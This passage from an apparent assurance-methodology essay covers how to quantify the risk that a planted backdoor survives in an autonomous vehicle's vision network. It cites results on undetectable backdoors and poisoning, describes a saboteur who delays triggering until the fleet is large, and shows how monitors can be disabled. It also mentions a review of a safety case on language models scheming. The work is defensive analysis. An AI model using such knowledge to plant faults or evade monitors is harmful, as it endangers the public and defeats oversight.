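Better scanners may not always solve the problem. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proved two results about an attacker who trains the model, such as a firm that trains networks for other companies.

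The first lets the attacker add a backdoor to any classifier. Someone who can only submit inputs and see the outputs could not find, with a feasible amount of computing, even one input on which the altered classifier differs from the original. The proof assumes that secure digital signatures exist, as does most of internet security. It does not cover an inspector who can examine the network's parameters.

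The second result applies to such an inspector, but only for certain simple networks whose training relies on random numbers. For these networks, no feasible test can distinguish an altered network from an unaltered one noticeably better than guessing, even with the complete network and all its training data. The proof assumes that particular mathematical problems are too hard for any practical computer, which cryptographers and statisticians widely believe but nobody has proved.

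If an inspection does no better than guessing, d is practically equal to f. The factor (1 − d)/(1 − f) is then close to 1, so a clean result leaves π almost unchanged, however much the inspection cost.

Later work has narrowed the conclusion without overturning it. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) studies a game in which the attacker must be able to plant a backdoor for a randomly chosen trigger and the defender tries to recognise the trigger when it arrives. The defender can win if the functions the network might compute are simple enough to learn efficiently from examples. For some more complicated functions, no efficient defence exists under standard cryptographic assumptions. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) shows that a defender can sometimes remove a backdoor that nobody can detect. Its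 methods require the correct answers to follow a simple mathematical pattern, such as a linear function of the input, and the correct reading of a street scene seems unlikely to do so.

Inspecting a vehicle's vision system may still be useful despite the theorems. Its network is not one of the simple kinds covered by the second result, and the assessor may well have its parameters. An attacker who can only add mislabelled photographs to the training data also has much less power than one who controls the training. The theorems matter most when an outside company trained the network and the assessor has reason to distrust that company. Reese and colleagues list cryptographically secure backdoors among the threats for which defences still need to be developed.

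### Control over data and training

Evidence about who could change the data, the training program and the finished network bears directly on π, even if nobody can recognise a backdoor. If an assessor attributes 3 percentage points of a 5% π to tampering with labels, and a rule that two people must approve every change would have stopped 90% of such attempts, π falls to 2.3%. The rule must have been in force when the company collected and labelled the data, because later controls cannot remove faults already planted. Hu and colleagues recommend trusted sources and screening for the initial training text but warn that filters would have to catch nearly all the poison, and Reese and colleagues stress that insiders with legitimate access remain a risk. The records may also be hard to obtain. When Ellison and colleagues reviewed one US defence programme, the government could not get much of the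 evidence they wanted without changing the contract. A regulator or buyer who expects to rely on such evidence should secure the right to see it before development begins.

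## Wording the claim and deciding on deployment

An assessor who has settled on a range for π can report the result in several ways, and a regulator may read them quite differently. For example, an assessor might want to claim parity with human drivers for a vehicle that has driven 200 million miles without a fatality, with θ = 0.9 and the same engineering goal as before. The assessor puts π between 0.1% and 2%.

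### Three ways to state the result

A conditional claim leaves π out:

> If nobody has planted a fault in this version of the vehicle, we can be at least 98.7% confident that its fatality rate on the kinds of road it has driven is no higher than that of human drivers.

A regulator can learn from this conditional claim what the driving record supports, and people who disagree about attackers can still agree on it. But the figure would be 98.7% even if π were 50%, so anyone who quotes it without the opening clause is making a claim that nobody has justified. The regulator may also assume that somebody has checked the condition when no security team was asked to.

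An overall claim includes π:

> Allowing for a probability of up to 2% that someone has planted a fault, there is at least 96.5% confidence that nobody has done so and that the fatality rate is no higher than that of human drivers.

At the lower end of the range, with π = 0.1%, the confidence is 98.6%. The regulator can compare these figures with the confidence the law or policy requires, but can't tell from them where the remaining doubt comes from. For a vehicle that certainly had no planted fault, confidence would reach the same 96.5% after about 104 million miles, and more driving would take it close to 100%. For the vehicle with π = 2%, confidence can never exceed 97.6%. A regulator who saw only the 96.5% for each vehicle might order more road testing for both.

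A single number can also look better founded than it is. *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025) gives the example of the Challenger disaster. Before the disaster, managers relied on numerical risk estimates although engineers had serious concerns about the shuttle's seals in cold weather. Words can mislead too, as when people planning the Bay of Pigs invasion understood the phrase "fair chance" in different ways.

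The third option is a pair of claims, with the combined figure beside them:

> If nobody has planted a fault, there is at least 98.7% confidence in parity with human drivers. A separate security argument supports a probability of at most 2% that someone has planted one. Together, these give at least 96.5% confidence in parity.

The regulator can now send each claim to people who can judge it. Bloomfield and Rushby call such a condition a side-claim in Assurance 2.0, their method for building and checking safety arguments. They multiply confidence in the main claim, given the side-claim, by confidence in the side-claim. For the vehicle, this gives 98.7% × 97.8% = 96.5%.

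The second factor is 97.8% rather than 98% because the clean record has raised the probability of a planted fault from 2% to 2.2%. Leaving out this update makes little difference when θ is high. But with θ = 0.1, π = 1% and 476 million clean miles, the conditional confidence is 95%. Multiplying it by 99% gives 94%. The correct overall figure is 86%, because the clean record has raised the probability of a planted fault from 1% to about 9%.

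A pair of claims can mislead if the two cover different things. For example, the security team may have studied whether a stranger can break into the vehicle over the internet, while the condition concerns everyone who handled the training data. Both claims should therefore define a planted fault in the same words and cover the same software version. The pair is then the best form for a deployment decision, because it shows which claim needs more work.

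### Supporting the condition

The security half needs its own argument. Regulators in several industries already require a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough, with evidence for each claim. In *Security-Informed Safety*, Bloomfield, Netkachova and Stroud (2013) took an outline safety case for a device such as a medical infusion pump and asked how each claim would have to change if somebody might attack the device. The hazards stayed the same, but the judgements about how likely they were to cause an accident changed, and a large part of the case had to address security explicitly.

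One claim in Bloomfield and colleagues' outline is that the supply chain delivers a device equivalent to the one the evaluators examined. In an ordinary safety case, this mainly depends on manufacturing quality. For the vehicle, it means showing that the network in each car is the one that drove the test miles, and that nobody could have replaced it in between. They also extend the usual question of whether software tools are trustworthy to cover tools that might add malicious code or be rigged not to report what they find.

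They want the case to describe the expected attackers and their resources. They also note that protective measures weaken as attackers become more capable, so the security half of the pair should have an expiry date even if the vehicle never changes.

A simple way to start is to go through an existing safety case and mark every assumption that would fail if somebody meant harm, as Bandur, Lawford and colleagues do in *Using Assurance Cases to Prevent Malicious Behaviour from Targeting Safety Vulnerabilities*. Their example is a takeaway coffee cup. The original case assumes that the cup contains no toxic material, and it includes protection of stored cups against damp and pressure. Neither is enough against a poisoner, so they add claims about who can enter the storeroom and whether anyone could tamper with a package unnoticed.

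In a vehicle's safety case, the same exercise would flag the assumption that errors in the photograph labels are accidental. Bandur and colleagues reject the view that protection against accidents is sufficient against malice. A safeguard designed for accidents doesn't help if someone has secretly sabotaged it.

The driving record does not belong in the security half. In *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) recommend testing evidence by dividing its probability if the claim is true by its probability if the claim is false. The 200 million clean miles are almost nine times as probable for a good vehicle as for one with a pfm just above the human rate. But they are 0.89 times as probable without a planted fault as with one, so they count slightly against the claim that nobody has planted a fault.

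### Recording a doubt that remains

Even a good security argument will leave some doubt. In Assurance 2.0, anyone who doubts part of an argument attaches the doubt to the relevant claim or step. A doubt stated as a specific objection is called a defeater. Developers can refute a defeater with evidence and keep it on file for later reviewers who have the same question. If the objection is right, the developers must change the argument or the system, unless the flaw is insignificant enough to accept as a residual doubt. Until they resolve the defeater, the challenged claim counts as unsupported rather than false.

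A clean inspection lowers π but doesn't refute the defeater "somebody may have planted a fault", and nobody has confirmed it either. The remaining option is to accept it as a residual doubt. Bloomfield and Rushby then require the developers to show that the chance of having misjudged the doubt, combined with its worst possible consequences, is below some threshold of concern.

One scheme sorts residual risks into four levels, including significant, minor and negligible. A significant risk exceeds the threshold by itself, so the developers have to remove or reduce it. Minor risks are individually below the threshold but might exceed it together, and they are manageable if their number and total severity stay low enough. Negligible risks do not matter even in large numbers. A planted fault in a fleet of 10,000 vehicles could easily be significant, while the same fault in a dozen tractors on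 fenced land might be minor.

Small risks add up across suppliers. If a vehicle has parts from 50 suppliers, each with an independent 0.1% chance of containing a planted fault, the chance that at least one does is 4.9%. This exceeds the threshold of about 4.25% at which no amount of driving can support 95% confidence in parity.

Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) allow two ways of handling a residual doubt in the numbers. An assessor may ignore it as negligible, or give it a probability and carry that through the argument. Ignoring the possibility of a planted fault produces the conditional claim, and giving it a probability produces the overall claim. An assessor who reports only the conditional figure as if it were the whole result has therefore treated sabotage as negligible, perhaps without noticing.

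The written record should show such a decision. *Defeater Cards* (2026) proposes a standard entry for each defeater, with its rationale, the assumptions behind it and its potential impact, and stresses that reviewers need this most when somebody has dismissed the defeater. An entry for the vehicle could note that one labelling contractor worked unsupervised, that the 2% limit on π assumes there was only one, and that a fault could affect every vehicle at once. If a second contractor were then discovered, reviewers would know to revisit the 2% limit.

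Some of the doubt concerns events after approval. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) includes a category for doubts about outside conditions that a developer cannot control, and mentions monitoring the safety case during operation as one way to manage them. Doubt about the value of q belongs in this category. Monitoring can't reveal a fault that has not yet caused a failure, but it can reveal that the fleet has doubled or that somebody has threatened the company, and either would be a reason to raise q.

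A regulator could also ask someone to argue the opposite case. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) describes how reviewers did this for Google DeepMind's argument that its language models lacked the abilities needed to scheme against their developers. The reviewers brainstormed reasons the conclusion might be wrong and developed the three most promising into structured counter-cases. A counter-case for the vehicle would name a person who could have planted a fault, a motive and a route past each check. If a reviewer can write a convincing one in an afternoon, a π of 0.1% is probably too low.

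### Letting a small fleet justify a larger one

Bishop and colleagues use the term "confidence bootstrapping" for gradual deployment in which each stage of failure-free operation justifies a larger one. Bloomfield and Rushby apply the same reasoning to airliners. A certifier initially needs confidence only in the first few aircraft for a few months, and about 10,000 hours of testing might be adequate for that.

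If θ = 0.92 and there is no planted fault, a clean record supports 95% confidence in five times as much further operation without failure. For a fleet of constant size, two clean months therefore support 95% confidence that the next ten will also be clean.

If a factory adds vehicles at a steady rate, the total distance grows with the square of time, which gives the earlier formula, √(k + 1) − 1. With k = 5, the result is 1.45, so one clean year supports about another year and a half. The production rate doesn't matter as long as it is steady. If the company opens an identical second factory after five years, the period covered falls from 7.2 years to 5.8, because the larger fleet will cover the same distance sooner.

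Starting small normally has a further advantage. If the vehicles are unsafe, the first accident will probably happen while few of them are on the road. An attacker who wants to do as much damage as possible takes this advantage away by waiting until the fleet is large. The planted fault then stays inactive during the pilot, and the pilot's success helps the company reach that size.

Suppose the company runs 100 vehicles in the first year, 1,000 in the second and 10,000 in the third, and the attacker would not target a fleet smaller than 10,000. Two years without an attack are then no evidence about the third. An assessor who lowered q because of them would weaken the claim just as the danger arrived.

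Setting q = 1 at every stage keeps the probability of survival conservative but gives the shorter horizons calculated earlier. The possible loss still grows tenfold with each expansion, however, and clean operation does not make that loss less likely.

### When every vehicle can fail together

Suppose 10,000 vehicles run identical software, and a trigger such as a date or a broadcast message reaches all of them. After a long clean record, the probability of a planted fault has risen from a π of 1% to 1.1%, and q is 0.1 for the coming year. The chance that the fault exists and somebody triggers it that year is then 0.011 × 0.1, or 0.11%. The expected number of failures across the 10,000 vehicles is 11.

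The same average could come from 10,000 vehicles that each had an independent 0.11% chance of failing during the year, but the two situations have little else in common:

| | Independent failures | One shared trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Expected failures in the year | 11 | 11 |
| Chance of no failures | 0.002% | 99.89% |
| Typical outcome | 5 to 18 | none |
| Worst realistic outcome | about 25 | 10,000 |

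Independent failures would provide a first failure to learn from after about a month, but a shared trigger might not. A year without failures would practically rule out the independent failures but would reduce the probability of a planted fault only from 1.1% to 0.99%, or not at all if the attacker was waiting for a larger fleet.

Some triggers, such as yellow squares on stop signs, affect only the vehicles that pass them, so the loss depends on how many pass before the operator notices and stops the fleet. A reliable way to stop every vehicle remotely is valuable against that attack but nearly useless against a trigger that activates on a set date.

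### The remaining choices

If the assessor can't lower π any further, the regulator can still limit the fleet, rely on a safety monitor, accept the risk or turn the claim down. The figures below use the same π and q. They count only accidents that the monitor is meant to prevent:

| Arrangement | Chance of a mass failure in the year | Vehicles one trigger can affect | Expected failures |
|---|---|---|---|
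| 10,000 identical vehicles | 0.11% | 10,000 | 11 |
| Fleet limited to 1,000 | 0.11% | 1,000 | 1.1 |
| Two independently built versions, 5,000 vehicles each | 0.22% | 5,000 | 11 |
| Monitor with a 2% chance of failing in the attack | 0.0022% | 10,000 | 0.22 |
| Monitor with a 30% chance of failing in the attack | 0.033% | 10,000 | 3.3 |

A limit on fleet size is reasonable when the company can meanwhile obtain evidence about π, for example by tracing the training data or commissioning another inspection. To keep the expected number of failures below one a year, the fleet could have at most 909 vehicles, or 90 if nobody can justify a q below 1. Raising the limit automatically with clean mileage would be bootstrapping again. The limit should also have an end date, because if q stays at 10% each year, the chance that somebody uses an existing trigger within ten years is 65%, which makes the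 overall risk about 0.7%.

Running two versions halves the size of the largest likely disaster but doubles the chance of a disaster. This suits a regulator who is mainly concerned that emergency services could not cope with the worst case.

Another option is to restrict the claim to a separately built and verified monitor, whose simple task can justify a high θ. The claim then covers only the accidents the monitor can prevent. It depends on the probability that the monitor fails during an attack on the main system, which may be far higher than its ordinary failure probability. If the same supplier built both systems, or both receive updates through the same channel, this probability may be closer to 30% than 2%.

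An attacker could target the monitor itself. Netkachova and Bloomfield (2016), in a later article also called *Security-Informed Safety*, warn that systems designed to stop when something goes wrong are easy to disable, because an attacker only has to make them stop. Relying on a monitor is reasonable in a mine, where halting a fleet of trucks mostly means lost production, but ten thousand cars braking at once on public roads could kill people.

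Accepting the risk is reasonable when the assessor has defended upper limits for π and q and the expected benefit is large. If the 10,000 vehicles drive 350 million miles in a year, human drivers would cause about 3.8 deaths over the same distance. If one in ten of the simultaneous failures would kill somebody, the planted fault adds 1.1 expected deaths, and accidental faults add about 0.1 for a vehicle with 200 million clean miles. On average the vehicles save lives, but there is a 0.11% chance of about 1,000 deaths in one day. The public should decide whether that is a fair exchange, and the developer should not make the decision alone by treating the doubt as negligible.

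Refusing the claim is right when nobody can defend any upper limit on π, which could happen if an outside company trained the network and will not release its records. It is also right if the required confidence is above the ceiling, for example if the law required 99% and π were 2%. The assessor can still report the conditional claim and say that the overall one is unsupported. That doesn't mean the vehicle is dangerous. If it is as good as its developer hoped, each year that refusal delays deployment allows nearly all of those 3.8 deaths to happen.

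### Errors to look for

| Error | Sign that reveals it |
|---|---|
| Reading classical confidence as the probability that the vehicle is safe | The report gives a confidence level but no prior |
| Using one worst-case prior for several claims | The same prior appears beside a bound on the pfm and a prediction of future operation |
| Dropping the condition | "Assuming no tampering" appears in an appendix but not beside the headline figure |
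| Treating clean miles as evidence against a planted fault | π falls as mileage rises, with no argument that ordinary driving would have met the trigger |
| Carrying q over from the pilot | The fleet or the period has grown and q has not changed |
| Hiding a mass failure in an average | The report gives expected failures or a rate per mile, but no largest loss |
| Counting a monitor as independent when it is not | The monitor and the main system share a supplier, a software tool or an update channel |
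| Giving too much credit to an inspection | The report omits the false-alarm rate or the number of earlier inspections |
| Counting miles from an older version in full | The mileage total spans several software releases, with no stated doubt about the updates |
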